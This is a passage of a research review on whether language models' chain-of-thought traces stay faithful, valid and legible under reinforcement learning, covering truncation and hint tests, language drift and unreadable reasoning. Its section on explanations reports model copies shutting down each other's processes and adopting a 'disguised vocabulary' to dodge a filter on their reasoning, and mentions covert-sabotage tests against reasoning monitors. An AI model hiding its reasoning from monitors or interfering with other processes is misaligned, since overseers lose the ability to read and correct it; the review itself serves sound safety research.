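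The researchers cut each reasoning trace short after each sentence in turn and made the model answer from what was left. If the model already gives its final answer from the first half, the second half did not change it. Giving the model its full trace instead of no trace changed its answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

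An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the trace is unfaithful, because the model may have reached the answer early and used the later steps to check it. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) replaces the later steps for each question with filler and counts those steps as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. This rule therefore counts any successful double-check as unfaithful.

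A version that needs less compute compares only the answers with and without a trace. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) found two problems with it. Weak models often favour one answer letter whatever the question, which makes their answers match with and without a trace. After a correction for this bias, the score closely tracked accuracy (R² = 0.74). Some link is unavoidable, because a model that is right on 90% of questions with a trace and 80% without must give the same answer on at least 70% of them. If training raises accuracy without a trace, this measure will indicate less faithful reasoning even if the model uses its traces exactly as before.

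**Inserting an error.** Another model rewrites one sentence of the trace to include a mistake, and the model that wrote the trace continues from there. If the pencil trace now begins with 4 × 12 = 46, a model that relies on its trace should end at 38. If it still ends at 40, it may have ignored the line, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. A researcher has to read the continuation to find out which. Lanham and colleagues got nearly the same ranking of tasks from this test as from cutting the trace.

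**Paraphrasing.** A model that has not seen the question rewords the first part of the trace, and the model that wrote the trace continues from the new wording. A drop in accuracy suggests that the original wording carried information beyond its ordinary meaning. Lanham and colleagues found almost no drop. But a paraphrase that loses a number can cause a false alarm, and the test could miss a code based on the order of the steps, since rewording can leave that order intact.

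**Replacing the text.** They also replaced whole traces with rows of dots to see whether the extra computation alone helped. It didn't, but dots are unfamiliar input and might hurt a model for other reasons. Sullivan and Koller avoid this problem by swapping in a trace of similar length written for another question. They then measure how much less likely the original answer becomes.

### Faithfulness: planting a hint

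In the hint test, the researcher adds a cue to the question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and keeps only the cases where the model switches to B. A judge model then checks whether the trace mentions the cue. If it doesn't, the researcher counts the trace as unfaithful.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a hint can shape the steps without being named in them. A trace compresses a large computation into a few sentences, so it may leave out an influence and still describe other parts of the reasoning accurately. Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result on three small models, using three kinds of hint: the professor hint, a tag in the question's metadata, and black squares marking the suggested option. The test classified at least 80% of traces as unfaithful in every setting, and nearly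 all for the tag and the squares.

Next they replaced those same traces with dots, which changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one model with the squares. They also trained models to forget single steps and then asked for the answer without a trace. For one model, at least half of the traces they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

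They then drew many samples per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* traces mentions the hint. With the professor hint, one model reached nearly 90% at *k* = 16, while the other two stayed below 50%. Drawing more samples hardly raised the chance for the tag and the squares.

Their last experiment separates two routes from the hint to the answer. Let *x* be the plain question and *x*ₕ the question with the hint, let *z* and *z*ₕ be the traces the model writes for each, and let *p* be the probability of the hinted answer. Averaged over questions,

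direct effect = p(xₕ, z) − p(x, z)

indirect effect = p(x, zₕ) − p(x, z)

For the indirect effect, the model answers the question without the hint, after reading a trace it wrote when the hint was present. Any shift must therefore come through the trace. With the professor hint, this effect differed reliably from zero for all three models on all three tasks, even though the traces never mentioned the hint.

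This is good evidence that a trace can matter without naming the hint. It is weaker evidence that the trace explains the answer, because a trace ending in "so it must be B" would also produce an indirect effect, whatever came before. The result from repeated sampling is also less reassuring than it looks, because a monitor usually has just one trace to read. If every question had the same chance of a mention, the model would need to mention the hint in only about 13% of traces to reach 90% over sixteen samples. Zaman and Srivastava reply that an only occasionally faithful model should show similar growth for all three kinds of hint. But the curves for the tag and the squares would also be flat if the model mentioned them in, say, one trace in a thousand.

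Much of the dispute is over what faithfulness should mean. A trace that argues for B without mentioning the professor may have helped produce the answer and still not show whether the professor influenced it. As this report uses the terms, the hint test is a better measure of monitorability for that one question than of faithfulness in general. Zaman and Srivastava themselves call it a useful measure of whether a model reports a known influence.

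The judge is another weakness. In a check against human labels, only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real, and it caught only 31% of the real mentions. Repeating the dots and forgetting tests on traces that contained no words from the hint still led to the same conclusions. There is also a selection problem over several rounds of training. If training makes the model better at resisting hints, fewer and different questions pass the first step, and that alone can change the rate of mentions.

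### Faithfulness: predicting other answers

If a trace shows what the answer depended on, a reader should be able to use it to predict how the model would answer a changed question. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes such a test. A second model, the simulator, reads the trace and predicts the author model's answer to a related question, which may add or remove evidence or change a hint. The useful measure is how much better the simulator predicts with the trace than without it. On the pencil problem, the gain would be close to zero because any competent simulator can work out the new sum without the trace. The test therefore needs questions where the model's behaviour is hard to predict from the question alone.

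A model's own account can also make predictions worse. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations that models gave after the fact, rather than traces. Before the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations did not help any of five simulators. After training, they helped weak simulators but misled strong ones with specific, confident predictions that were often wrong. The paper cites a more positive result by Mayne and colleagues and suggests that the tasks may account for the difference. So this score can change with the choice of simulator and altered questions, as well as with the traces.

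*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) concludes that these tests measure different aspects of faithfulness, and that training a model to do well on one may not improve its results on the others. The results therefore don't combine into a single faithfulness score.

### Validity

An automatic step checker tests each line of a trace. It can be an arithmetic checker like Zhang's, a theorem prover like the one Poesia and colleagues used, or a process reward model, which is trained to score individual steps. The usual measure is the share of correct-answer traces in which every checked step passes.

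The share of traces that pass depends heavily on the number of steps checked. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of good steps, it will reject 18% of flawless ten-step traces and 33% of flawless twenty-step ones, so longer reasoning looks worse. A program that reads only equations will also pass more traces if the model starts to do its sums in words or skips them, because there is less to reject.

Checkers also tend to be tested on easier errors than they encounter in use. Roytburg and colleagues gave their weak monitors some traces with planted errors and others with errors the author model had made on its own. On GPT-OSS-120B's mathematics traces, the main monitor's F1 score, which penalizes both missed errors and false alarms, was 0.83 for planted errors and 0.47 for natural ones. The natural errors came from harder problems, which probably explains part of the gap.

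### A worked example

The scores below are invented. They describe a model whose accuracy stays at 86% through ten rounds of self-training.

| Measure (invented data) | Round 0 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Accuracy without a trace | 40% | 41% | 40% |
| Judge's legibility score (0–4) | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Outside readers' hits, average over ten cuts | 34% | 29% | 18% |
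| Same answer after losing the second half of the trace | 52% | 63% | 81% |
| Answer changes after an error in the first half | 58% | 57% | 59% |
| Accuracy after paraphrasing the first half | 85% | 81% | 70% |
| Trace mentions the hint that changed the answer | 20% | 31% | 45% |
| Simulator's gain from reading the trace (percentage points) | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Traces that pass the step check | 66% | 74% | 83% |
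| Steps checked per trace | 6.1 | 4.0 | 2.2 |

The model probably still works through its trace but now finishes by the halfway point. The rise in the fifth row alone would suggest that the model increasingly decides first and justifies later, but accuracy without a trace hasn't changed, and errors planted in the first half still change the answer as often as before.

Outside readers have become much worse at guessing the answer, although the judge still rates the text as equally fluent. One harmless explanation is that the model no longer repeats the numbers from the question, which a researcher could check by giving readers the question too. The drop after paraphrasing is more worrying because it suggests that the model now relies partly on the exact wording. The researcher should first confirm that the paraphrases kept every number and step. If they did, and readers still guess poorly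 when given the question, encoded reasoning becomes a serious possibility.

The hint row shows a real but narrow improvement. The model reports planted cues more often, but its traces are now less useful for predicting what it will do on other questions.

Validity improved only because the chains have fewer steps. If errors are independent, a 66% pass rate over 6.1 steps means that about 6.6% of steps fail. In round 10 about 8.1% fail, so individual steps have become slightly less reliable.

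Other patterns would point to other kinds of drift. If accuracy without a trace had climbed to 80% and planted errors had stopped changing the answer, the model would be relying less on the trace, even if the trace scored perfectly for legibility and validity. If only the step check had worsened, with the number of steps unchanged, the model would probably be making more mistakes that cancel out or don't affect the answer.

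## Reasoning that becomes hard to read

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) showed that language can decay when only the end result is rewarded, several years before reasoning models existed. The study used two small translation networks, one that turned French into English and another that turned that English into German. Both had already learned to translate from human examples, so the English started out normal. Further training rewarded the first network when the second was likely to produce the correct German, but did not score the English itself. During this training, the second network learned to translate whatever English it received.

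The data were image captions with human versions in all three languages, so the researchers could measure the drift directly with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap in wording with a human translation. The ranges in the last two rows cover four versions of the fluency reward.

| Training | English | German |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the starting models | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second network only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
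| Both networks, reward for the German only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with an added reward for fluent English | 21.63–25.05 | 26.88–27.67 |
| Both, with rewards for fluent English and for matching the picture | 23.65–26.24 | 27.82–28.08 |

When training rewarded only the German, the English lost more than half its score. A caption about an old man in a black jacket came out as "a old teaching black watching on the table table table table table table". The second network wrote "mann" in the German even though the English never mentions a man. Another model wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human English had "child", although nothing in the training data linked the two words. Grammar suffered more than content, and the drifted model produced "to" in only 22% of the places where the human text had it, compared with 62% for the most constrained version. For nouns, the figures were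 38% and 43%.

The decay of the English contributed very little to the gain in German, most of which came from training the second network alone, with the English frozen. Adding rewards for good English then improved both languages. These results are consistent with Sullivan and Koller's theorem that a looser cap on drift raises the highest possible reward, because training without a cap may fall far short of that maximum.

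A reasoning model is similar, except that one network both writes and reads the trace. If its use of a word shifts, its reading of that word can shift too. But the translation networks were tiny and their German improved throughout the experiment, so it is more a precedent for this mechanism than an example of answers staying stable.

### Small language models at equal accuracy

In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller looked for the same effect in three base models: Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (1 billion) and Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion). They trained each model on GSM8K in two ways, by supervised training on the dataset's worked solutions and by RLVR. They ran each combination of model and method with five random seeds, for 30 runs in total.

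Supervised training gave better accuracy for Llama and Gemma, and RLVR did for Qwen. The researchers therefore also compared saved copies of the models with nearly equal accuracy, measuring legibility with the partial-trace test from the previous section. The legibility figures below are the area between the RLVR and supervised curves. A negative number means that readers found the RLVR traces harder to follow. The sign and relative size of the areas matter most.

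| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy before training | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after supervised training | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Outside readers, best copies | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Outside readers, equal accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Readers from sibling runs, best copies | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| Readers from sibling runs, equal accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

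Llama and Gemma wrote less legible traces after RLVR than after supervised training, but Qwen did not. This fits Sullivan and Koller's hypothesis that drift comes from tasks that are new to the model. Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve the problems, whereas Qwen could often solve them before training. However, Qwen then invented and answered more problems, and the scoring counted only its last answer. Its first answer was right in another 41% of cases, so about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop.

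The traces did affect the answers. When the researchers replaced a trace with one from another question, the probability of the original answer fell by around 60 percentage points for Llama after RLVR, around 40 for Gemma and nearly 90 for Qwen.

The most important of several confounds is probably the comparison with supervised training. The supervised models learned to imitate short, clear solutions, so their traces may have become easier to follow than the base models'. Sullivan and Koller compare the two kinds of trained model with each other but don't score the base models' traces, so the gap could come from RLVR making traces worse, supervised training making them better, or both.

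Pacing also affects the score, as it did in the pencil example. In a problem about sheep in three towns, the supervised trace adds all three numbers in its last line and gets 260. The RLVR trace first gives the total for the three towns as 80 + 160 = 240, and only then adds the third town's 20. A reader who sees the trace up to that point will guess 240. Calling 240 the total for three towns is a mistake, but anyone could follow the trace and spot it. Other RLVR examples reverse a subtraction ("2 − 25 = 23") or give the price of grooming a dog as the price of the dog. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that this careless language is nowhere near as strange as what some leading models write.

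Llama and Gemma also got most problems wrong, and the test included those traces. Matching accuracy equalises the number of wrong answers, but not how confused the reasoning behind them is. The outside readers had only 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, so a larger monitor might easily read traces that were hard for them. The contrast between new and familiar tasks is based on one model, which also comes from a different family.

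Some of the drift may have been common to all the RLVR runs. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted in its own direction, because RLVR runs of Llama and Gemma were worse at reading their siblings' reasoning than supervised runs were. But the supervised runs had all copied the same solutions, which would make them easy for one another to read. The gap between RLVR and supervised runs was also smaller when siblings did the reading than when outsiders did, in all four comparisons for these two models.

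### Trying to produce unreadable reasoning

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes a deliberate attempt to make reasoning traces unreadable. The project was part of the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. The researchers used RLVR on mathematics problems to further train two small models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They varied three kinds of pressure during this training.

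Temperature controls how often a model picks unlikely tokens. At the usual temperature of 1, a token might be 10,000 times less likely than the most likely one. At 1.5, the same token is only about 460 times less likely, so a trace of several hundred tokens will often contain a few odd ones. If the answer is still correct, the reward reinforces those tokens along with the rest of the trace.

At a temperature of 1.5, with a small added bonus for unpredictable text, accuracy on GSM8K stayed level or rose in various runs while nonsense tokens became increasingly common. This is the closest any experiment in this section comes to reasoning drift in the strict sense. The researchers saw little or no strange text at a temperature of 1.3 or without the bonus, although it did appear without the bonus in a longer run on about 64,000 problems. The model from that run still wrote some nonsense when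 they lowered the temperature back to 1, so it had learned to produce it.

The nonsense tokens did not seem to contribute to the reasoning. The text between them was complete and readable, and they mostly replaced filler words and sometimes names. The same tokens, including "Schedulers", "Illuminate" and a Chinese phrase for "does not mean", appeared in runs with different seeds. High temperatures degraded the text of the final answers as well as the reasoning.

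**Distance from the starting model.** Developers often add a penalty that keeps a model's outputs close to those of the model it started from. The researchers reversed this penalty, rewarding the model for moving away. The model often kept its correct, readable reasoning and added hundreds of punctuation marks at the end, an easy way to differ from the starting model. At a low sampling temperature of 0.3, it often didn't do even this, and its traces stayed normal after two passes through the training problems.

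**Length budgets.** This setup was meant to push the model into a private shorthand by giving it a tight length budget. A correct answer earned 1 point, and a response lost 0.002 points for each token it was over or under the target length, so a 500-token miss cancelled the point for a correct answer.

With a mix of 10-token and 500-token targets, the model cut its responses to the 10-token problems to around 270 tokens and still got 86.5% of them right, compared with 88.8% on the 500-token problems. With a fixed target of 50 tokens and about 30,000 problems, it learned to hit 50 exactly and mostly stopped doing useful reasoning. A more gradual schedule brought responses down to about 180 tokens, but accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. The remaining reasoning was not always coherent, but people could generally read it.

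None of these runs produced reasoning that was compressed, unreadable and still effective. This is somewhat reassuring about length budgets, which developers commonly use. But small models may be unable to invent a working shorthand, and the researchers trained only a small set of added weights.

### Strange text in released models

Some released models write much stranger text than any of these. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a post by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, reports that when OpenAI's o3 reasons about hard science questions, its traces typically start out odd but legible and soon fill up with words like "vantage", "parted" and "illusions". Sullivan and Koller reproduce a piece of GPT-5's reasoning from an evaluation by METR, an independent testing organisation. The excerpt includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", followed shortly by an ordinary announcement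 of the final code steps.

To study how common this is, Arun Jose gave 14 models questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, in 2025, with the answer options removed. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3 235B and six Claude models. The other four had not gone through this kind of reinforcement learning themselves. GPT-4o graded the traces, giving higher scores to less legible text.

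Every reasoning model Jose tested, except the Claude models, sometimes wrote illegible traces and then returned to normal language for the answer. Traces tended to become less legible as they went on. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained further to make R1, almost never wrote illegible text. Jose concluded that reinforcement learning was the likely cause of the illegibility.

The R1 part of this evidence has not replicated. Jose had accessed R1 through a service that routes requests to different hosting companies, and his went to Targon. Nostalgebraist ran the same code on the same 100 questions, with three samples each, through another host, Novita. The average illegibility score was 2.28, compared with 4.30 in the original. No trace scored above 5, whereas 29.4% of the traces in Jose's paper scored above 7.

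Novita's copy also gave better answers, with 28.8% incorrect compared with 40.3% of Targon's. On the questions where Targon's traces were least legible, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. Both hosts appear to have used the same reduced numerical precision, so precision doesn't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that Targon set the model up badly. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so nobody can check against an official copy.

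Jose found this convincing and wrote that bad hosting had contaminated his results. He thinks the Qwen results may be less sensitive to the host, but isn't confident. Anyone measuring drift could mistake a fault in the software that runs a model for an effect of training. Some answers can also stay correct despite such a fault, since the faulty copy still got more than a third of the questions right.

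One of the results that Jose thinks may survive concerns whether models need their illegible text. He tested this on QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. Forced to answer from only the legible part of its trace, QwQ lost 53% of its accuracy, and incorrect answers rose by 36%. (The grader also allowed partly correct answers, so the two figures need not match.)

Jose cut the trace at the first chunk that the grader scored 6 or higher, discarded everything after that point, and made the model answer at once. The discarded part could include readable reasoning and even the conclusion. Cutting a clear trace at the same place would probably also lower accuracy, so the 53% does not measure how much the strange text contributed.

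In a second, more informative test, Jose drew 100 samples from QwQ for every question and checked whether the more legible attempts at a question were more often right. The correlation was positive for some questions and negative for others, with an average close to zero (r = 0.061).

### Anthropic's training review

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights, describes an automated review of several hundred thousand training transcripts. The review's most notable finding was illegible reasoning in a few reinforcement learning environments when the model reasoned for a long time. The model used invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis. It typically returned to a more normal style shortly before calling a tool or replying to a person.

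The worst case was a card puzzle. Near the end of training, the model started in understandable language, but in most episodes with long reasoning the text gradually became incomprehensible. The published extract is a chain of card symbols, arrows, skulls and abbreviations joined by hyphens, with a German swear word and a long scream.

Parts of the extract make sense with some patience. The game seems to resemble FreeCell, with three spare cells for setting cards aside. The model lists four cards that would need a cell at the same time (6♠, J♦, 9♥ and 2♣), writes "FOUR" and adds four skulls. Later it adds cards to the cells one by one, writes "FULL", and looks for a different order of moves. If this reading is right, at least part of the extract is an argument about the puzzle in very dense notation.

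Anthropic calls the extract an extreme example. More generally, it describes Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with a lot of jargon and clipped sentences. It also reports rare passages that are almost completely illegible. This is good evidence that a leading model's traces became less readable over a training run, but a review like this can't isolate the cause because many things change during training.

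### Explanations for the strange text

Researchers have proposed at least five explanations, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | How it would arise | What it predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A more efficient language | Training favours wording that fits more reasoning into fewer tokens | Strange traces are shorter or more accurate than plain ones |
| Harmless leftovers | A correct answer reinforces every token in its trace, including useless ones | The model does as well without the strange text |
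| Resetting the context | Filler puts distance between the model and a failed line of reasoning | A fresh approach follows, and any other filler would work |
| Natural drift | Nothing pulls the language back to normal | Runs drift apart, with no gain in accuracy |
| Deliberate hiding | The model avoids wording that a monitor would catch | Strange text appears where there is something to hide |

The evidence that hard-to-read reasoning is more efficient is weak so far. QwQ's legible and illegible attempts did about equally well, R1 did better when its traces were readable, and the translation networks improved when they had to write proper English. In SPAR's experiments, direct pressure to be brief didn't produce an unreadable shorthand either. Text that looks compressed may not even save tokens. DeepSeek-V3.2 sometimes shortens "Fish" to "Fs" when it reasons about ordering puzzles, which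 uses two tokens instead of one.

Still, these results don't rule out that the strange text is efficient. Jose's correlation concerns accuracy, not length, and a model might resort to strange text mainly when an attempt is going badly, which would hide any benefit. Sullivan and Koller also cite work by Zhu and colleagues (2026), who used prompts to compress text into a form that language models can read but people can't. An efficient unreadable code is therefore possible, but there is no good evidence that training on answers alone leads to one. The card puzzle is perhaps the best candidate because its symbols for cards and columns are compact, although the skulls and the scream don't shorten the text.

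The leftovers explanation fits the SPAR results well. If a model accidentally repeats a word just after a good step and then answers correctly, the reward makes both the step and the repetition more likely.

In a less harmless version, a token carries no information but has become the model's cue for its next step. Deleting it would hurt accuracy even though a reader has missed nothing, so simple deletion tests are hard to interpret. The edited text is also unfamiliar to the model, as rows of dots are. As a better experiment, the SPAR researchers suggest training one copy of a model on the original traces and another on the same traces without the gibberish, then comparing their accuracy.

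The idea that filler resets the context rests mostly on anecdotes. In one published trace, o3 repeats words such as "vantage" and "escalate" many times, writes that it is going insane, and then returns to the task. The filler might help the model in the way a break helps a person clear their head, but the trace would look the same if the model had fallen into a loop and eventually got out of it.

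The evidence for natural drift is mixed. The limited understanding between Sullivan and Koller's sibling runs supports it. The tokens that SPAR's runs had in common count against pure chance, because something in the starting model must have made them more likely. Chance alone should also produce changes slowly when the training set is large, as calculated earlier. Drift seems more plausible for gradual changes in what words mean, such as "punk" for "child", than for sudden gibberish.

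Deliberate hiding has the least support as a general explanation. Anthropic found the worst text in a card puzzle, where a model has nothing to hide. Its review found little sign of deceptive actions, and in a test of covert sabotage, Mythos 5 was generally worse than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, at hiding its intentions from a monitor that read its reasoning. In one exception, several copies of Mythos 5 were working on mathematics problems in a folder they shared by mistake, and some kept shutting down the others' processes. Some copies wrongly blamed the shutdowns on a keyword filter applied to their reasoning and decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". So a model can choose obscure wording when it thinks something is screening its reasoning. This incident doesn't show whether training against a monitor teaches the same habit.

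The effect of any of these causes could grow within a single trace. A model continues from the text it has already written, so a few odd tokens make further odd tokens more likely. That would explain why the card puzzle reasoning decayed gradually, and why Jose found the worst text late in the traces.

Different explanations can also apply at different stages of training. Nonsense might first appear as a leftover. A model that uses it even slightly, say as a marker for "try something else", could then do a little better than one that writes it at random, and training would reinforce the use. If so, the gibberish would look harmless in tests early in training, even if later tests showed that the model's performance depends on it. Current evidence better supports leftovers and drift as starting points, but text that starts either way could still become useful to the model.

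### Are the traces readable with effort?

Some researchers think the alarm about models developing new languages is exaggerated, because most strange traces are just dense. Late in a long trace, DeepSeek-V3.2 drops verbs and spaces and occasionally uses a Chinese word where it fits the sentence, such as the one for "at least", much as a bilingual person might when writing notes in a hurry.

One trace contained a Chinese phrase with a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one, a mistake people make when they type Chinese by sound. A model doesn't type, so it most likely picked up the error from human writing. This supports the view that the model's reasoning has shifted toward the more informal human text it learned from, and that a patient reader can still understand it.

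Dense jargon can often be translated too. Sullivan and Koller give an example in the style of Anthropic's models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. A reader who knows the game can also understand some of the card puzzle extract.

A commenter on nostalgebraist's post goes further, arguing that even R1's apparent gibberish has a structure that people could learn. This is much less convincing, because the gibberish came from a copy of the model that was probably faulty, and the answers that came with it were worse, so there may be nothing in it to learn. When Jose asked a Claude model to explain one of these passages, the model's only answer was that it was confused, which may well have been the correct response.

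There are also good objections to the milder claim. Personal notes are human writing, yet they can be useless to anyone but their author. Decoding takes time and background knowledge, and a monitor has to do it for a huge number of traces, most of them on subjects less well-defined than a card game. If separate runs develop their own habits, a reader who has learned one model's shorthand may have to start again with the next.

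Words that change their meaning are a bigger problem than words that make no sense, because a reader of gibberish at least knows that something is missing. A sentence about a punk sitting on a rock seems clear, so a reader who doesn't know that "punk" now means "child" will misunderstand it without noticing. The change was visible in the translation experiment because there were human captions to compare against, but a reasoning trace usually has no such reference text.

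Readable traces from current models are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they may not show what training on answers alone would have produced. Developers may have trained the traces to read well, either directly or by starting from older, cleaner traces, and they often don't disclose this.

A researcher can check an individual case by adapting the paraphrase test from the previous section and having another model translate the strange part of a trace into plain English. Running the same test on ordinary traces would show how much translation alone lowers accuracy.

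## Reasoning that stops explaining the answer

A trace can stay readable but stop explaining the answer that follows it. The model may have learned a shortcut that bypasses the steps it writes. It may settle on an answer early, then keep writing as if the question were still open. Or it may use the written steps but leave out something else that influenced the answer.

Suppose the pencil problem had three options, with 40 in the middle. Three models could write the same three correct lines but arrive at 40 in different ways. One picks 40 because the middle option is usually right. Another recognises the problem and settles on 40 before writing out the sums. A third does the sums but would have stopped at 58 if the question hadn't mentioned that the teacher got 40.

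### Shortcuts

The broadest evidence on shortcuts comes from an experiment by Yu and colleagues on 40 tasks, which used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They cut each trace at every token and measured how likely the final answer already was at that point. The resulting score is 0 when the trace makes no difference to the answer. By the end of training, 18 tasks scored below 0.1. In one of them, the model has to apply a list of operations to a matrix, such as mirroring or cropping. Accuracy rose, but the traces turned into vague plans that never showed an intermediate matrix.

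The researchers then trained the model to answer the same tasks immediately, without reasoning first. It did about 5 percentage points better on average on tasks where the original traces had ended up with little influence and little information, but 18 points worse on the rest. In the first group, the trace was not helping accuracy, so rewarding correct answers created no pressure to improve it.

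Traces reliably became more influential and more informative only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. In 63% of tasks with smaller gains, the trace alone became a poorer guide to the answer. Tasks with smaller gains are closer to reasoning drift, where answers barely change. Tasks whose traces had little influence or information before training tended to stay that way.

RLVR on models that answer questions about images produces a cruder mismatch, in which the reasoning supports one answer and the model gives another. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), before training, the rate of correct answers that contradicted their reasoning was 5.88% on multiple-choice questions and 1.76% on open-ended ones. Training that rewarded only the answer greatly increased both rates. In a typical multiple-choice case, the reasoning reached one option and the model then gave the letter of another.

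*CORA* (2026) also found that mismatches between the reasoning and the final answer often became more common during training. When the two disagreed, the final answer was right more often than the answer the reasoning pointed to. One would expect this if training improves how the model gets from question to answer but improves its written reasoning less.

In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off between accuracy and consistency. When they started some traces with a false statement about the image, some models defended it and still chose the correct option. They call this a loss of faithfulness, but state that they measure only whether the trace and the answer agree, so a model that settled on an answer early and then justified it well would pass their test.

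### Following the gap through training

Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, watched a gap between traces and answers open and then close. They trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts, such as people's heights, and on questions that combine those facts, such as which of three people is tallest. Each question in the training data came with a correct trace that listed the relevant values. The test questions covered people who had not appeared in any combined question during training. The researchers tracked this quantity:

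gap = (share of answers correct) − (share with both answer and trace correct)

The share of questions that the model answered correctly after a wrong trace started near zero, because the model could do very little. It peaked in the middle of training, then fell as the accuracy of the traces caught up with that of the answers. With more people to compare or sort, the peak was higher and the decline came later. Pengmei and colleagues conclude that the model first finds a shortcut and only later learns the procedure.

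The measure can't distinguish a shortcut from a harmless slip. If the true heights are 65, 72 and 68, a trace that gives the shortest person's height as 60 counts as wrong, although it still supports the right answer. The recovery probably depended on the supplied traces, which kept training the model towards correct steps. Self-training with an answer filter has no such correction and would keep the wrong traces written at the peak. The study is therefore a better guide to how a gap might open in self-training than to whether it would close.

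In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) found a gap that appeared and persisted, but they studied reasoning in hidden states, not in text. Hidden states are the internal numbers a model normally uses to pick its next word. In latent reasoning, the model feeds them back to itself instead of writing the step down. The COCONUT method starts training with written steps and replaces them one at a time with hidden states.

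The test questions describe a network of links and ask which of two candidates can be reached from a starting point. The researchers changed the links so that the other candidate became the correct answer, then counted how often a model that had originally answered correctly switched its answer too. Over ten passes through the training data, COCONUT's accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, while the share of correct answers that switched after the change fell from 69.5% to 28.3%.

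In a later check, the model with hidden reasoning got 97% of edited questions right when the edit left the answer unchanged and 21% when the edit changed it, so the edits were not simply confusing it. A model trained to write out its steps followed 72.5% of the changes, and a model trained to answer directly followed 0.3%. The model with hidden reasoning had moved most of the way from the step-by-step model's behaviour to the direct-answer model's.

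This doesn't carry over directly to written traces. The drop came when the training schedule removed written steps, and delaying that stage delayed the drop. Self-training keeps written steps in its data, even if nobody checks them. Question format also mattered. During training, the answer became less sensitive to the hidden states on GSM8K problems with two options, probably because two options leave more room for a shortcut, but it became more sensitive on open-ended versions of the same problems.

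In a small study, *Self-training Language Models for Arithmetic Reasoning*, Kadlčík and Štefánik (2024) compared a 3-billion-parameter model's written reasoning before and after training it on a continuous stream of its own solutions to school mathematics problems. One version learned only from solutions with correct answers, by ordinary fine-tuning. Another used KTO, a method that also learns from failed solutions. They then read 20 correct solutions from each model and counted how many had each of five flaws.

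| Flaw | Original model | Fine-tuned on correct solutions | KTO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A step contradicts earlier ones | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Numbers lack units or subjects | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| No reasoning at all | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Part of the reasoning is missing | 1 | 20 | 3 |
| Text is incomprehensible | 6 | 0 | 6 |

After fine-tuning on correct solutions, the model's accuracy on the kind of problem used in training rose from 26.3% to 41.2%, but none of the 20 traces contained everything a reader needed to check the answer. Those traces came from GSM8K, where accuracy fell from 43.2% to 27.4%, so the answers weren't stable on that test. The KTO model improved on both tests, and its traces looked much like the original model's; a difference of two traces in 20 could easily be chance. Since the fine-tuned and KTO versions used the same answer check, the way a model learns from filtered solutions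 may matter as much as the filter.

### Invalid steps after clean training

A model can write invalid traces even if it was trained only on valid ones. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on artificial grade-school problems. Because a program generates these problems, a checker can determine exactly which quantities each step should use. The training problems needed at most 15 operations, and every trace was valid and had no unnecessary steps. They then tested the model on problems that needed up to 23 operations.

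They also trained one model without traces and others on traces with scrambled opening sentences. The last row below shows a model trained with about 29% of the trace scrambled.

| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, valid training traces | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Share of those correct answers with an invalid trace | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |
| Accuracy, no traces | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |
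| Accuracy, partly scrambled traces | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |

On the hardest problems, 750 of the 2,376 correct answers followed an invalid trace. About half of those traces had no fault in form or arithmetic and failed only when the program compared them with the problem, usually because a step used the wrong quantity. In one of the paper's examples, the number of salivary glands in a manatee and the number of manatees in a salt marsh are both 21. A trace that adds the number of manatees when it should add the number of glands still gets the right total, and a reader who checks only the sums will find nothing wrong.

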